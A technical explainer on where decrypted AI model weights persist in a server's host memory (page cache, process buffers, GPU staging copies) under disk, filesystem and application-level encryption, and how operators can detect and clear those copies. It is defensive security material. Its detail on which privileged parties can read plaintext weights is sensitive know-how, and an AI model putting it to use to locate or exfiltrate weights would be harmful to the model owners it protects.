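# Where decrypted model weights reside in host memory during loading and serving

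## How a weight file becomes a running model, and who can read host memory

An AI model's weights are the numbers learned in training. A large language model has billions of them, arranged in arrays called tensors. Someone who has the weights and a description of the model's layers has nearly everything needed to run it, so a company that wants to keep a model private may encrypt the weight files on disk. But a GPU, the processor that does most of a model's arithmetic, needs unencrypted weights, so a program must decrypt them before use. On most servers, the decrypted bytes then pass through host memory (the server's main RAM, attached to the CPU) on their way to the GPU's own memory.

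The people who administer a server can usually read its host memory. What they could find there depends on how many plaintext copies (regions of memory that hold decrypted weights) the loading software makes and what happens to each one afterward. Some copies last a fraction of a second, while others remain for as long as the server runs.

### Weights and the safetensors format

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026), a study of how the widely used serving program vLLM starts up, uses Qwen-1.8B as an example. Its parameters, about 1.8 billion of them, take 2 bytes each in a 16-bit format, so about 3.6 GB has to be loaded into GPU memory.

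Most openly shared models come as safetensors files. Hugging Face, a company that runs a large site for sharing models, designed the format because older files based on Python's pickle could run malicious code when loaded. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), safetensors is now the site's default format.

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies the file's layout. The first 8 bytes hold a number, N. The next N bytes are a header in JSON, a common text notation for structured data, which lists every tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is tensor data, which must not contain gaps. Positions are counted from the start of that data, not from the start of the file.

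Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows part of the header from the weight file of GPT-2, an early language model. One tensor, "h.10.ln_1.weight", has type F32 (4 bytes per number), a shape of 768, and offsets running from 223,154,176 to 223,157,248. The difference is 3,072 bytes, or 768 times 4. The numbers are stored consecutively and uncompressed, in the form a program will use. The format as specified has no encryption, so anyone who wants encrypted weights has to encrypt the file or the disk it is stored on. After decryption, the tensor data in memory is identical to the tensor data in the original file.

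Large models are split across many such files, and a separate index records which file holds each tensor. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows the index for BLOOM, an open model with 176,247,271,424 parameters in a 2-byte format. The index lists a total size of 352,494,542,848 bytes, which is exactly 2 bytes per parameter.

### An example model and server

For example, a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each has 140 GB of weights, split evenly over 30 safetensors files of about 4.7 GB each. The model runs on four GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Each GPU holds a quarter of the weights, 35 GB, leaving 45 GB mostly for the working data of the requests it is answering. The host has 1 TB of RAM.

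These figures are illustrative and do not describe a particular machine, but they are fairly ordinary. Two of Kabakibo and colleagues' four test servers had 2 TB of RAM and the other two had 251 GB. The proportion of RAM that the weights fill matters more than the absolute numbers. One copy takes 14 per cent of the example host's RAM and two take 28 per cent, so the host can hold several without running short and does not have to discard any. On a 251 GB server, one copy would fill more than half the memory and a second would not fit.

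### Why encryption at rest stops helping

Encryption at rest protects a file only while it is stored. Someone who steals the drive or copies a backup gets ciphertext. Once a program with the key decrypts the file to use it, the plaintext is in memory, and the encryption on disk doesn't affect who can read it there.

Asad and Grunseid (2026) state in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that during inference (the running of a trained model) the weights are plaintext in host memory and on the link to the GPU, where a sufficiently privileged party can read them. They give this as motivation for measuring the speed of protected servers, not as a finding. The statement is broader than necessary, because a model that fits in GPU memory runs from the copy there. Whether host memory still holds the weights an hour after loading depends on the loading software,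 the operating system and the settings of both.

### Pages, addresses and direct memory access

Linux manages physical memory in pages, usually 4 KiB each, so the example's 140 GB fill about 34 million of them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview* explains that every memory access by a program uses a virtual address, which the processor translates into a physical one using page tables that the kernel maintains.

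This arrangement keeps ordinary processes out of each other's memory. It also lets one physical page appear at several virtual addresses. Four processes, one per GPU, may each map the same 4.7 GB weight file while RAM holds only one copy. A count of plaintext copies must therefore be based on physical pages, because adding up the memory use reported for each process can count the same page several times.

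The two kinds of memory that matter most for weights are the page cache and anonymous memory. When a program reads a file, Linux puts the contents in the page cache so that later reads need not go to the disk, and they can stay there long after the program has finished with them. Anonymous memory is process memory with no file behind it, such as the heap, where a program keeps the data it creates as it runs. Linux can reclaim pages of either kind when free memory runs low. It can drop an unmodified cache page because the disk still has the contents, but it has to write a modified anonymous page to swap space on disk first. If that page held decrypted weights and the swap space is unencrypted, the plaintext is then on disk.

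Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device such as a GPU read or write host memory without the CPU copying each byte. According to lecture slides hosted by Purdue University, the hardware checks the addresses only once, at the start of a transfer, so if the kernel moved the data partway through and put something else in the same physical location, the device would continue with the wrong bytes. Programs avoid this by using pinned memory, which the kernel will not move or swap out. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel cannot reclaim DMA buffers until their user frees them. Memory pressure may therefore eventually clear weights from the page cache, but not from a pinned buffer.

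### The path from storage to the GPU

On an ordinary server, the weights move from storage to GPU memory through the page cache, process memory and a staging buffer. Which of these three intermediate locations hold plaintext depends on where the decryption happens. The following walkthrough assumes that Linux already reads the files as plaintext.

The serving program opens one of the 30 files and reads the header, which lists where each tensor is stored. As it reads further, the kernel fetches the data from storage into the page cache. To make the data available at the program's own addresses, the kernel can either copy the bytes from the page cache into anonymous memory, which creates a second physical copy, or map the file, which makes the cached pages themselves accessible at those addresses. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, explains that the system brings a mapped file's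 pages into physical memory only as the program accesses them, but a program that accesses every weight still reads every byte. Kabakibo and colleagues report that vLLM normally maps safetensors files, with the tensors in CPU memory before the transfer to the GPU.

The weights are then transferred from host memory to the GPU. NVIDIA's *How to Optimize Data Transfers in CUDA C/C++* explains that the GPU cannot read directly from pageable memory, which is host memory that the kernel can move or swap out. The driver therefore allocates a temporary pinned array, copies the data into it, and sends the data to the GPU from there. The pinned memory tutorial from PyTorch, the library most of these models run in, gives the same explanation, as does ezyang (2026) in *Pinned memory*, a post on the PyTorch developers' site. While this staging buffer is in use, it holds an additional plaintext copy of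 the part of the weights being transferred.

The account may not hold on every machine. Two days after that post, ezyang (2026), in *Host-to-device syncs are bad too*, reported experiments on a GB200, a recent NVIDIA system, in which the GPU appeared to read pageable data larger than 64 KB directly, without a staging copy. Smaller pieces seemed to travel inside the stream of commands from the CPU to the GPU. The evidence is thin because AI models ran the experiments, the driver is closed source, NVIDIA does not document this behaviour, and ezyang offers the interpretation as a belief. A GB200 also connects its CPU and GPU by a faster and closer link than the PCIe bus in most servers, so the result may not apply to those servers. A careful assessor would assume that the staging copy exists on a given machine unless tests on that machine show otherwise.

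Once each GPU has its 35 GB, the model can run. Some loaders shorten this path, but for safetensors itself, loading directly onto accelerators without needless staging in CPU memory was still on the roadmap that Hugging Face published in April 2026.

Kabakibo and colleagues found that models of up to 16 billion parameters loaded in half a second to five seconds when the files were already in RAM, and that loading made up only 7 to 10 per cent of total start-up time. A server may then run the same model for weeks, so whatever remains in host memory after loading matters much more for the confidentiality of the weights than the seconds spent loading them.

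### Who the privileged readers are

A privileged reader is a person or program with the rights to read memory it does not own. On a machine without special protection, there are two main kinds.

Root is the administrator account of a Linux system. Root on the host can in principle read the memory of every process, any file in the page cache, and the kernel's own data. This includes the memory of containers, because a container is a set of processes that have a restricted view of the system but run on the host's kernel like any others. Root can also see which process or file a region of memory belongs to, and its addresses.

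The other kind is whoever operates the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The customer has root inside a rented virtual machine, and the cloud provider controls the hypervisor underneath. Cohere's *Security Model*, the documentation of a hosted AI service, describes the infrastructure provider as highly privileged and able to read anything in host memory unless confidential computing is used. Cohere sells protection against this, but the description is uncontroversial. The hypervisor handles the virtual machine's RAM as a range of physical pages, and its operator can in principle read all of them, including those the customer's system has marked as free. The pages are not labelled with file names or process boundaries, but the guest kernel's records of both are in the same memory.

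Locking down root inside a virtual machine therefore gives a customer no protection against the provider. Linux has not traditionally defended against the provider either. Reshetova and Bilbao write in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that kernel developers have historically planned for attackers in ordinary user programs and for a limited set of outsiders who reach the kernel through a network or a hardware port. When Intel engineers proposed on the Linux kernel mailing list that a protected guest should stop trusting its hypervisor, they called it a big change in the threat model. An ordinary guest still relies completely on the hypervisor, and only memory encryption by the processor changes that.

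Asad and Grunseid add two groups to those who can read host memory, people with physical access to the machine and other tenants who have gained sufficient privilege. An ordinary user account on the same host cannot read other processes' memory, because the page tables prevent it.

### Live, freed but intact, overwritten

Each plaintext copy of the weights is in one of three states: live, freed but intact, or overwritten. A copy is live while something, such as the serving process or the kernel, still owns the memory. A weight file in the page cache is therefore live even after the program that read it has exited. A copy is freed but intact when its owner has released the memory but nothing has yet written over it. It is overwritten, and therefore gone, only when new data or zeros have replaced the weights.

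Memory that has been freed but not cleared is easy to overlook, because the tools administrators use every day report it as free. Releasing a page changes the kernel's records of who may use it but does not necessarily change its contents. Chow, Pfaff and colleagues (2005) found in *Shredding Your Garbage* that common operating systems and applications took no steps to remove data promptly from memory, so data could survive there for days or weeks, and in some cases across a reboot. Their systems are two decades old, and Linux has since gained settings that clear pages, so these durations do not transfer directly to a modern GPU server. But a freed page still keeps its contents until something reuses or clears it, and a host with 1 TB of RAM and a 140 GB model may go a long time before it needs any particular page again.

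## Where decryption happens decides which copies are plaintext

Data from storage passes through several layers before a program receives it, and any of these layers can decrypt it. Layers below the one that decrypts handle ciphertext, and layers above it handle plaintext. The page cache is roughly in the middle, so it fills with plaintext if the drive or the kernel decrypts the weights. If the program decrypts them, the cache holds only ciphertext and the plaintext is in the program's own memory.

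### Self-encrypting drives and dm-crypt

A self-encrypting drive contains its own encryption hardware. Once the host has unlocked it, the drive decrypts every block before sending it, so the host receives only plaintext. The page cache therefore holds plaintext weights, as does any further copy the serving program makes.

The Linux kernel's disk encryption, dm-crypt, decrypts data one step later, on the host's CPU. It presents an encrypted disk as a second, virtual disk that appears unencrypted, and the administrator mounts a filesystem on that. Most people manage dm-crypt with cryptsetup, a command-line tool, and LUKS, a disk format that keeps the encrypted volume key on the disk itself. Ciphertext passes through host memory on its way from the disk, but only plaintext reaches the page cache. On the example server, either method can leave all 140 GB of plaintext weights in the cache.

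While a dm-crypt volume is open, its key has to be in kernel memory. A self-encrypting drive keeps its encryption key inside the drive, but the host still needs a key to unlock it, and that key can remain in host memory. cryptsetup's *v2.7.0 rc0 ReleaseNotes* describe this flaw with drives that follow OPAL, a common standard for self-encrypting drives. The kernel kept the unlocking key because OPAL also requires it to lock the drive again, but failed to discard it after locking. The key therefore stayed in host memory while the volume was supposedly inactive, and the kernel could unlock the drive automatically when the machine woke from suspend.

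### Filesystem encryption

Filesystems such as ext4 can also encrypt chosen directories, each with its own key, through the kernel's fscrypt library. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*, fscrypt encrypts each block of a file independently, so the kernel can decrypt just the parts that a program reads. The kernel puts the decrypted blocks in the page cache and does not keep the ciphertext there.

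A stacked filesystem sits on top of an ordinary one, which stores the encrypted files, and both encrypted and decrypted copies can end up in memory. With eCryptfs, an older stacked filesystem, the page cache holds the encrypted pages of the lower file and the decrypted pages of the upper one. According to the documentation, fscrypt nearly halves memory use by avoiding this duplication. On the example host, a stacked filesystem could fill 280 GB of page cache with 140 GB of weights. Only half of the cached data would be plaintext, so the exposure is no greater than with fscrypt, but an assessor who judged exposure by cache size would overestimate it by a factor of two.

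Many encrypted filesystems use FUSE, a Linux interface that lets an ordinary program provide a filesystem. These filesystems are usually stacked too. When the serving program reads a weight file, the kernel passes the request to the FUSE program, which reads ciphertext from the lower filesystem, decrypts it in its own memory and returns the plaintext to the kernel. The kernel may then cache that plaintext as the contents of the upper file. Some FUSE filesystems can turn this caching off for ordinary reads, which leaves only ciphertext in the page cache. Turning it off doesn't help much with a loader that maps its weight files, because mapping gives the process access to cached pages.

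All of these methods protect stored data, but fscrypt provides "only limited protection, if any at all, against online attacks" on a running machine, according to its documentation. Once someone has added the key, fscrypt doesn't hide the plaintext from other users of the same system, so file permissions have to restrict access. Anyone who can read arbitrary kernel memory can obtain every encryption key in use.

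A newer edition of the Linux kernel documentation describes a partial remedy, hardware-wrapped keys. With these, someone who can read kernel memory cannot obtain the master keys or the keys that encrypt file contents, and so cannot decrypt the rest of the disk. However, the weights that the server has already loaded are still plaintext in the page cache.

### Decryption inside the application

When the serving program decrypts the weights itself, the kernel treats the encrypted weight file like any other file and caches it as ciphertext. The number of plaintext copies then depends on how the program arranges its buffers.

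Tensorizer is a model loader, with its own file format, from the GPU cloud company CoreWeave. According to tensorizer's *Tensor Encryption*, it splits the weights into chunks of up to 2 MiB and encrypts each one separately with XSalsa20-Poly1305, a cipher that also detects changes to the data. Tensorizer stores each chunk's authentication code elsewhere, so the ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext. It can therefore decrypt a chunk in place, writing the plaintext over the ciphertext. This avoids a second buffer, and process memory never holds a full ciphertext copy alongside a full plaintext copy.

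The documentation gives a speed of 31 GiB per second on about 26 CPU cores, probably limited by RAM or CPU cache speed. At that rate the example's 140 GB would take a little over 4 seconds, some of which would overlap with downloading the file. Because decryption runs on CPU cores, every chunk of an encrypted model is plaintext in host memory for at least a moment. This applies even though vLLM's *Loading models with CoreWeave's Tensorizer* says that Tensorizer loads tensors "directly to the GPU" and so uses less CPU memory.

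Tensorizer encrypts only the weights. CoreWeave warns that the tensors' names, data types and shapes stay readable, along with some hashes, so someone who has only the file can still learn a good deal about the model's design. Tensorizer's examples also include a command-line tool that writes a decrypted copy of an encrypted file. Running that tool on the serving host puts plaintext back into the page cache, and also onto the disk unless the output goes to an in-memory filesystem.

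OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models, leaves encryption to the application developer. Under its 2023.3 guide to encrypted models, the developer allocates a temporary block of memory, decrypts the model into it and passes the block to the toolkit's loading function. In the sample code, this block holds the entire weights file as plaintext. The code passes the toolkit a reference to the block, without making another copy at that point. It never overwrites the block, so a program that follows the sample exactly will free the memory with the plaintext still in it.

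The guide also mentions that OpenVINO could not read weights from memory for models in ONNX, another common format, if the weights were in a separate file. A developer with such a model would have to give the toolkit a decrypted file, which again puts plaintext in the page cache or an in-memory filesystem.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds encryption to the safetensors format. Its library decrypts tensors one at a time inside the serving process, and the published version briefly holds two plaintext copies of each tensor.

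The table compares what each method leaves in host memory. The process memory entries cover what the loading software holds before any GPU staging buffer.

| Where decryption happens | Page cache | Process memory |
|---|---|---|
| Self-encrypting drive | Plaintext | Plaintext if the loader copies the file; no separate copy if it maps the file |
| Block layer (dm-crypt/LUKS) | Plaintext | Same as above |
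| Filesystem (fscrypt) | Plaintext | Same as above |
| Stacked filesystem (eCryptfs, many FUSE filesystems) | Ciphertext, and usually plaintext too | Same as above; with FUSE, also brief plaintext in the filesystem program |
| Application: Tensorizer | Ciphertext, if the file is local | One buffer that changes from ciphertext to plaintext chunk by chunk |
| Application: OpenVINO sample code | Ciphertext | Plaintext of the whole weights file |
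| Application: CryptoTensors, 2025 version | Ciphertext | Two plaintext copies of a tensor at the peak |

### Closing a volume or removing a key

Locking the encrypted disk after the model has loaded generally doesn't protect the weights already in memory, because locking affects only the keys and future reads.

For dm-crypt, the relevant commands are luksSuspend and close. luksSuspend freezes an open volume and wipes its key from kernel memory. Any operation that needs the disk then waits until someone supplies the key again. According to the cryptsetup manual, including the one supplied with version 2.8.2 (cryptsetup, 2025), the command does not remove plaintext that may be in caches. After luksSuspend, the example server could therefore still have 140 GB of plaintext in its page cache, and programs could keep reading it because those reads don't involve the disk.

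The command may not remove every copy of the key either. A user on the cryptsetup issue tracker suggested that the kernel keyring, a separate store for keys, also holds the volume key, and that luksSuspend leaves that copy in place. The user said they might be mistaken, so an assessor would need to test this on the system in question.

The close command goes further by removing the virtual disk and wiping the key from kernel memory, according to the manual text quoted in *Dev RAM Wipe Old Notes*, a document from the Linux distribution Kicksecure. The kernel will not remove a virtual disk in use, so the administrator has to unmount its filesystem first. Unmounting makes the kernel free the filesystem's cached pages, which still hold the plaintext unless the kernel is set to clear freed pages.

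The fscrypt documentation describes its own version of this in more detail. When a user asks the kernel to remove a master key, the kernel wipes the key and tries to evict every cached file that the key had unlocked, along with the separate key for each file. There are several exceptions:

- If a program is still using a file, the kernel keeps that file's key. A server that still has its 30 weight files mapped would therefore keep the keys for all 30. The documentation advises closing the files before removing the master key.
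- The kernel cannot wipe copies of the master key held by ordinary programs. Whatever program supplied the key should erase its own copy immediately afterward.
- The kernel generally frees decrypted file contents without wiping them, so parts may be recoverable from free memory even after the keys have gone. The documentation offers a kernel setting as a partial solution, at some cost in speed.

None of these operations affects the weights on the GPU or plaintext that a program has copied into its own memory. A model that runs entirely from GPU memory can keep serving requests after the operator closes the encrypted volume, as long as the loader no longer needs the files. Closing the volume still helps, because it removes a key that could decrypt everything else on the disk and lets the kernel release the cached weights.

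When an application decrypts its own weights, the page cache holds ciphertext and the process holds the key, at least during loading. A privileged reader who obtains both can recover the weights, even if every plaintext buffer has already been overwritten. The application may have no volume to close, but it should still erase the key as soon as the last tensor has loaded.

### CryptoTensors and its buffers

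CryptoTensors is a useful example because its paper reports both the buffers and their sizes. The format's main design problem is that a loader needs the safetensors header to find each tensor. If the header is encrypted with the tensors, the loader has to decrypt the whole file before it can use any of it. CryptoTensors therefore leaves the header readable, digitally signs it and encrypts only the tensors.

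Each tensor has its own random 256-bit key and is encrypted with AES-GCM, a widely used standard that also detects tampering. The header stores the tensor keys, encrypted with a master key. As in Tensorizer, the ciphertext is as long as the plaintext, so every tensor keeps its original position in the file. The encryption adds about 0.25 KB per tensor to the header, or 178 KB for Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters in 707 tensors. The owner can also encrypt only some tensors, leaving the rest as plaintext on disk and in the page cache.

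To load a model, the library checks the signature and the access policy in the header, and fetches the master key from a local file or a remote key service. It decrypts each tensor only when the program first requests it, then caches the plaintext so that later requests can skip decryption. In one test with PyTorch, the first access to a tensor took 0.458 seconds and the second took 0.193 seconds. The cached plaintext stays in host memory for longer than a single use requires.

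The test tensor was about 300 MiB, but loading it required nearly 900 MiB at the peak. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to three buffers. The Rust library reads the tensor from disk into the first, decrypts it into the second, and copies the result into a third, which belongs to Python. The first buffer holds ciphertext and the other two hold plaintext, so at the peak the process has about 300 MiB of ciphertext and 600 MiB of plaintext.

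The same ratio appears when a test program loads a complete model. Loading Qwen3-32B with PyTorch used a peak of 185,507 MiB when the model was encrypted, almost exactly three times the 61,886 MiB used when it was not. If the split is the same as for the single tensor, about 124,000 MiB of the encrypted peak was plaintext, or two full copies of the model. With NumPy, another Python library, the encrypted peak was similar, at 186,359 MiB, but this was only about 50 per cent more than the unencrypted peak, because NumPy already holds two copies of an unencrypted model. The percentage increases in the paper are therefore a poor guide to how much plaintext is in memory.

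These figures come from a benchmark that reads every tensor directly through the library. When Zhu and colleagues loaded the models in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, host memory use peaked much lower. Qwen3-32B peaked at 9,753 MiB when encrypted and 6,139 MiB when not, while its weights took up 61 GiB on the accelerator, so host memory never held the whole decrypted model at once.

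The paper does not report how long the cached plaintext lasted in those runs. Encryption added 3,462 MiB to the peak for the 8-billion-parameter model, 3,573 MiB for the 14-billion one and 3,615 MiB for the 32-billion one, so the increase barely changed while the model became four times as large. Large models usually come in files of a few gigabytes each, so the library most likely caches the plaintext of one file at a time and releases it when the loader moves on to the next. If so, the cache is short-lived in practice, and the remaining plaintext is in freed memory.

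The results for vLLM are harder to interpret. Encryption raised the peak for Qwen3-32B by 43 MiB, from 12,753 to 12,796 MiB. The model's average tensor is about 88 MiB, so the increase is too small to account for one decrypted tensor of that size. The peak may have occurred in another phase of start-up, or the measurement may have missed a process that did part of the loading, so the small increase is not evidence that vLLM kept plaintext out of host memory.

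The additional buffers also slow loading. Loading the 300 MiB tensor in PyTorch took 0.41 seconds, of which decryption took only 0.055, copying the encrypted data 0.185, and converting the result to a Python object 0.168. Loading Qwen3-32B in Transformers took 108 seconds instead of 21. Removing the unnecessary copies would both speed up loading and reduce the amount of plaintext.

A later open-source library based on the paper, also named CryptoTensors, makes some of these changes. According to its documentation, Python can use the decrypted buffer without copying it, and the current format encrypts tensors in 2 MiB chunks. In the source code of version 0.2.3, decryption overwrites the ciphertext in place. These changes should reduce the library's plaintext copies of each tensor from two to one.

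Zhu and colleagues do not claim that either version protects against a privileged reader on the serving host. They assume an attacker who has the complete model file and any available tools but not the keys, such as someone who downloads the file from a public site or steals a backup. Their threat model excludes attacks that read memory, and they describe no step that wipes the plaintext buffers. A company that wants to keep its weights from its cloud provider needs additional protection.

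### Decryption on the GPU

If the GPU decrypted the weights, the page cache, process memory and staging buffer could all hold only ciphertext. None of the three application-level methods described here works this way. Tensorizer and CryptoTensors decrypt on the CPU, and OpenVINO's sample code decrypts into host memory before the toolkit receives the model. These methods therefore can't be used to measure the overhead of GPU decryption.

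The file formats would allow decryption on the GPU. Tensorizer can decrypt its 2 MiB chunks independently and in any order, which suits the GPU's parallel design. The loader would have to send the ciphertext and authentication codes to the GPU and run a decryption program there before the model could start. It would also have to avoid any step that needs plaintext on the CPU, such as converting the weights to another number format. Speed would be a weak reason to do this, since the CPU can already decrypt a large model in seconds.

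If the GPU decrypted the weights, the key would still pass through host memory on an ordinary server. A privileged reader who captured the key during loading could use it to decrypt the ciphertext in the page cache. GPU decryption would help against someone who gained access later, because a program can reliably erase a 32-byte key but may have trouble finding and clearing every copy of 140 GB of decrypted weights.

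Homomorphic encryption would avoid plaintext weights, since it allows a program to compute directly on encrypted numbers, but it is far too slow for this purpose. Zhu and colleagues cite work in which a fully encrypted model of about 100 million parameters, 1/700 the size of the example model, needed several minutes for a single forward pass (the computation that produces one token of output).

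## The operating system's file cache after weights are read

When the drive or the kernel decrypts the weights, the page cache can hold the longest-lasting plaintext copy in host memory. On the example server, all 140 GB could still be there weeks after the model began answering requests.

### How a read fills the cache

The ordinary way to read a file is a buffered read, in which a program repeatedly asks the kernel for the next stretch of bytes. The kernel handles each request as follows:

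1. It looks in an index of the file's cached pages. Each file has its own index, attached to the inode, which is the kernel's record of that file.
2. If a page is missing, the kernel takes a free page of RAM, adds it to the index and fills it from storage. On a dm-crypt volume, it decrypts the data before marking the page as valid.
3. It usually fetches some of the following pages too, since a program that has read one part of a file often needs the next. This is called readahead.
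4. It copies the requested bytes into the program's own buffer and leaves the cached page in the index.

After the last request, a 4.7 GB weight file occupies about 1.15 million cached pages. Mapping the file also fills the cache because, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Cache*, normal reads, writes and memory mappings all go through it.

Writes also go through the cache, so downloading a model can leave its weights in memory before the server starts. Any other program that reads the files, such as a backup agent, can have the same effect. NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading*, a guide for its Dynamo serving software, suggests computing a checksum of every weight file after reorganising the files on disk. This reads every byte, so an operator who empties the cache and then runs the check will probably put the weights back in it.

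Some loaders fill the cache by design. When the weight files are on a network filesystem (NFS or Lustre) and would fit in 90 per cent of the available RAM, vLLM by default starts background threads that read them all into the page cache ahead of the loader.

### Why the pages outlive the server process

The kernel indexes cached pages under the file's inode, so they do not belong to any process. Copying the weights to the GPU leaves the source pages unchanged. When the serving process exits, the kernel closes its files, removes its mappings and frees its anonymous memory, but the cached pages stay in memory.

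Removing a container often leaves the cached pages in memory too. Operators commonly keep the weights in a host directory mounted into the container, and deleting the container doesn't delete those files. If the weights are in the container's own writable layer, deleting the container deletes the files and releases their cached pages.

When a virtual machine reads a file, the guest's kernel caches it, and the host may separately cache the virtual disk that contains it. If the guest decrypts the data, the host's cache holds only ciphertext. If the host decrypts the disk before presenting it to the guest, both caches can hold plaintext, and clearing the guest's cache does not clear the host's. A network file server also has its own page cache, which its clients cannot clear.

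### When the kernel reclaims cached pages

According to Linux-MM's *Pageout and kswapd*, an older guide to the kernel's memory management, Linux may cache files in all the memory that the kernel and processes don't need. It starts reclaiming that memory only when too few pages are free.

Huawei Cloud's documentation describes how the kernel reclaims memory when it runs low. When free memory falls to a threshold called the low watermark, a kernel thread named kswapd begins reclaiming pages in the background. If a program requests memory and there still isn't enough, it has to wait while the kernel reclaims more pages. If that also fails, the kernel usually kills a process as part of its out-of-memory handling. The kernel generally reclaims file pages first, and clean (unmodified) ones take the least work to reclaim. Pages from weight files are almost always clean because a server doesn't need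 to modify them.

The kernel also has to choose which file pages to evict, and traditionally it uses two lists. Newly read pages generally start on the inactive list, repeated use moves them to the active list, and the kernel evicts from the inactive one. A newer method, the multi-generational LRU (least recently used), sorts pages into several generations by age and evicts from the oldest. It also tracks how often programs need pages again soon after eviction, and adjusts its choices accordingly. The Linux kernel documentation describes clean, unmapped pages that a program has used only once as "the best bet" for eviction, and weights that a loader has read once and then unmapped fit that description.

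Under either method, the weights are therefore among the first pages evicted when memory runs short, but a large host may not run short for a long time. Suppose the example server has 140 GB of cached weights and its programs use another 60 GB. That leaves about 800 GB free, and under default settings kswapd would start evicting pages only when free memory fell to roughly a gigabyte or two. If logs and other files added 10 GB to the cache each day, the server would take about 80 days to reach that point. A backup that read a terabyte of other files could bring it there in one night. How long this copy lasts depends on the host's other work, so an assessor can't derive it from the model or the loader alone.

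Memory limits on containers can shorten the time that weights stay in the file cache. Linux enforces these limits through control groups (cgroups) and normally counts a cached page against the group whose process first brought it into memory. If a container with a 64 GB limit reads a 140 GB model, the kernel has to evict earlier pages to make room for later ones, and at most 64 GB can stay cached under that container's limit. However, if a download job in another container had already cached the files, their pages would count against that container's limit. A memory limit therefore only roughly caps how much of the model is exposed, and even under a tight limit the most recently read part can stay in memory.

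### Checking what is still cached

The usual memory summary on a Linux server gives one total for cached data, with no breakdown by file. The fincore tool shows how much of each named file is in the page cache. If the whole example model were still cached, fincore would show about 4.7 GB for each of its 30 weight files.

Programs can get the same information from the kernel. The Linux man-pages' *posix_fadvise(2)* describes one method, which is to map the file and call mincore for a snapshot of which pages are resident. Mapping a file for this purpose does not load it. Since version 6.5, Linux has also had a call named cachestat, which needs only an open file. It returns the number of cached pages in a given range and separately counts dirty pages, whose changed contents the kernel has not yet written to storage.

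An assessor should take these readings after the model has finished loading and again some hours later, because a backup or a second server process may have read the files in the meantime. A reading of zero means that no pages of the file remain in the cache, but the bytes may still be in memory, since freed pages can keep their contents.

### Clearing the cache deliberately

The most precise method is to call posix_fadvise with the option POSIX_FADV_DONTNEED. The call tells the kernel that the program won't need a given range of an open file soon, and the kernel then tries to free the cached pages in that range. A length of zero extends the range to the end of the file, so one call per file, or 30 calls, would cover the example model. Operators who cannot change the serving program can make the same call with a command-line tool, fadvise.

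The call is only advice, and it can succeed without freeing every page. The kernel keeps several kinds of page:

- **Mapped pages.** If any process still has a page in its page tables, the page stays. A loader that maps its files has to unmap them before the call can work. With four processes, one per GPU, the last of them has to finish first.
- **Dirty pages.** According to the Linux man-pages, the kernel may start writing these to storage, but does not free any that remain unwritten. This matters just after a download, when the program should call fsync, which forces the data to storage, before asking the kernel to drop it.
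- **Locked pages.** A note on an earlier revision of Linux man-pages' *posix_fadvise.2* quotes the kernel source, which limits the operation to unlocked pages. The kernel locks a page briefly while reading or changing it. Pages that a process has deliberately fixed in RAM with the mlock call are normally mapped too, so they also stay.
- **Partial pages.** If the range starts or ends partway through a page, the kernel keeps that page.

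If several processes share the files and one drops a file from the cache while another still needs it, the second process has to read it from storage again, which slows loading and refills the cache. The simplest arrangement is to wait until every GPU has its weights, drop all the files together, and use fincore to confirm that they are no longer cached.

A related option, POSIX_FADV_NOREUSE, is weaker. It tells the kernel that a program will use the data only once. It did nothing from Linux 2.6.18 to 6.2. Since 6.3, it has let the kernel ignore accesses to mapped pages when choosing what to evict. This may lead to earlier eviction, but the pages still stay in memory until memory runs short.

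A proposed change to vLLM, pull request 35929, would drop weight files from the cache after loading on machines where the CPU and GPU share memory. The change is meant to free memory for the model, but it would also reduce how long plaintext weights stay in the cache. Version 0.23.0 does not include it. In that version's source code, as published in July 2026, the function that reads safetensors files contains no call to posix_fadvise, so operators have to clear the cache themselves.

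Root can also use the drop_caches control file to make the kernel discard clean cached pages across the whole host. Sysctl Explorer's *drop_caches*, which reproduces the kernel's own description, advises running sync first so that fewer pages are dirty. This method has the same limits as posix_fadvise, so mapped weights stay in the cache.

Using drop_caches also discards cached data that other programs need, and reading it back can take considerable disk and CPU time, so the kernel's documentation recommends against using it outside testing and debugging. The Linux kernel's *drop-pagecache*, the change that introduced it, describes a debugging feature for getting consistent results from filesystem benchmarks. On a machine dedicated to one model, the side effects may be small enough to accept. Each use normally leaves a line in the kernel log with the name and ID of the process responsible,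 so an assessor can check whether a clearing script has run.

Deleting the weight files also clears their cached pages, but only once no process has them open or mapped and no other hard link (a second directory entry for the same file) remains. NVIDIA notes that in the standard Hugging Face download directory, the files under "snapshots" are symbolic links to the data under "blobs", so deleting them leaves the data files and their cached pages untouched. If the weight files themselves are deleted, the server must download the model again before its next start.

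Unmounting the filesystem releases its cached pages without deleting any files, so it suits a dedicated encrypted volume. The kernel refuses to unmount a filesystem in use. A "lazy" unmount only hides the filesystem from new users, and the cached pages remain until the last existing user has finished. The pages also remain if another container still has the filesystem mounted.

By contrast, ordinary reclaim under memory pressure can evict mapped pages after removing them from the page tables, and dirty pages after writing them out. Pages that a process has locked with mlock stay in memory.

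### Reading without caching

A program can avoid the cached copy by opening the file with the O_DIRECT flag, which requests direct I/O. The data then goes into the program's own buffer instead of the page cache. On a dm-crypt volume, the kernel decrypts the data on the way, so the buffer receives plaintext. This plaintext is still in host memory, but the program controls the buffer and can reuse or overwrite it for each piece of the model. With a 1 GB buffer, the example server would hold about 1 GB of plaintext at this stage instead of 140 GB.

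Direct I/O generally requires the buffer's address, the position in the file and the length of each read to be multiples of a block size. A program cannot combine it with memory mapping, which always uses the page cache. In directories encrypted with fscrypt, it works only under certain conditions, and the kernel otherwise falls back to a buffered read without reporting an error. A direct read also leaves existing cached pages in place, so weights cached during an ordinary download will still be there. An operator should therefore check whether the weights are in the page cache even when the loader is supposed to bypass it.

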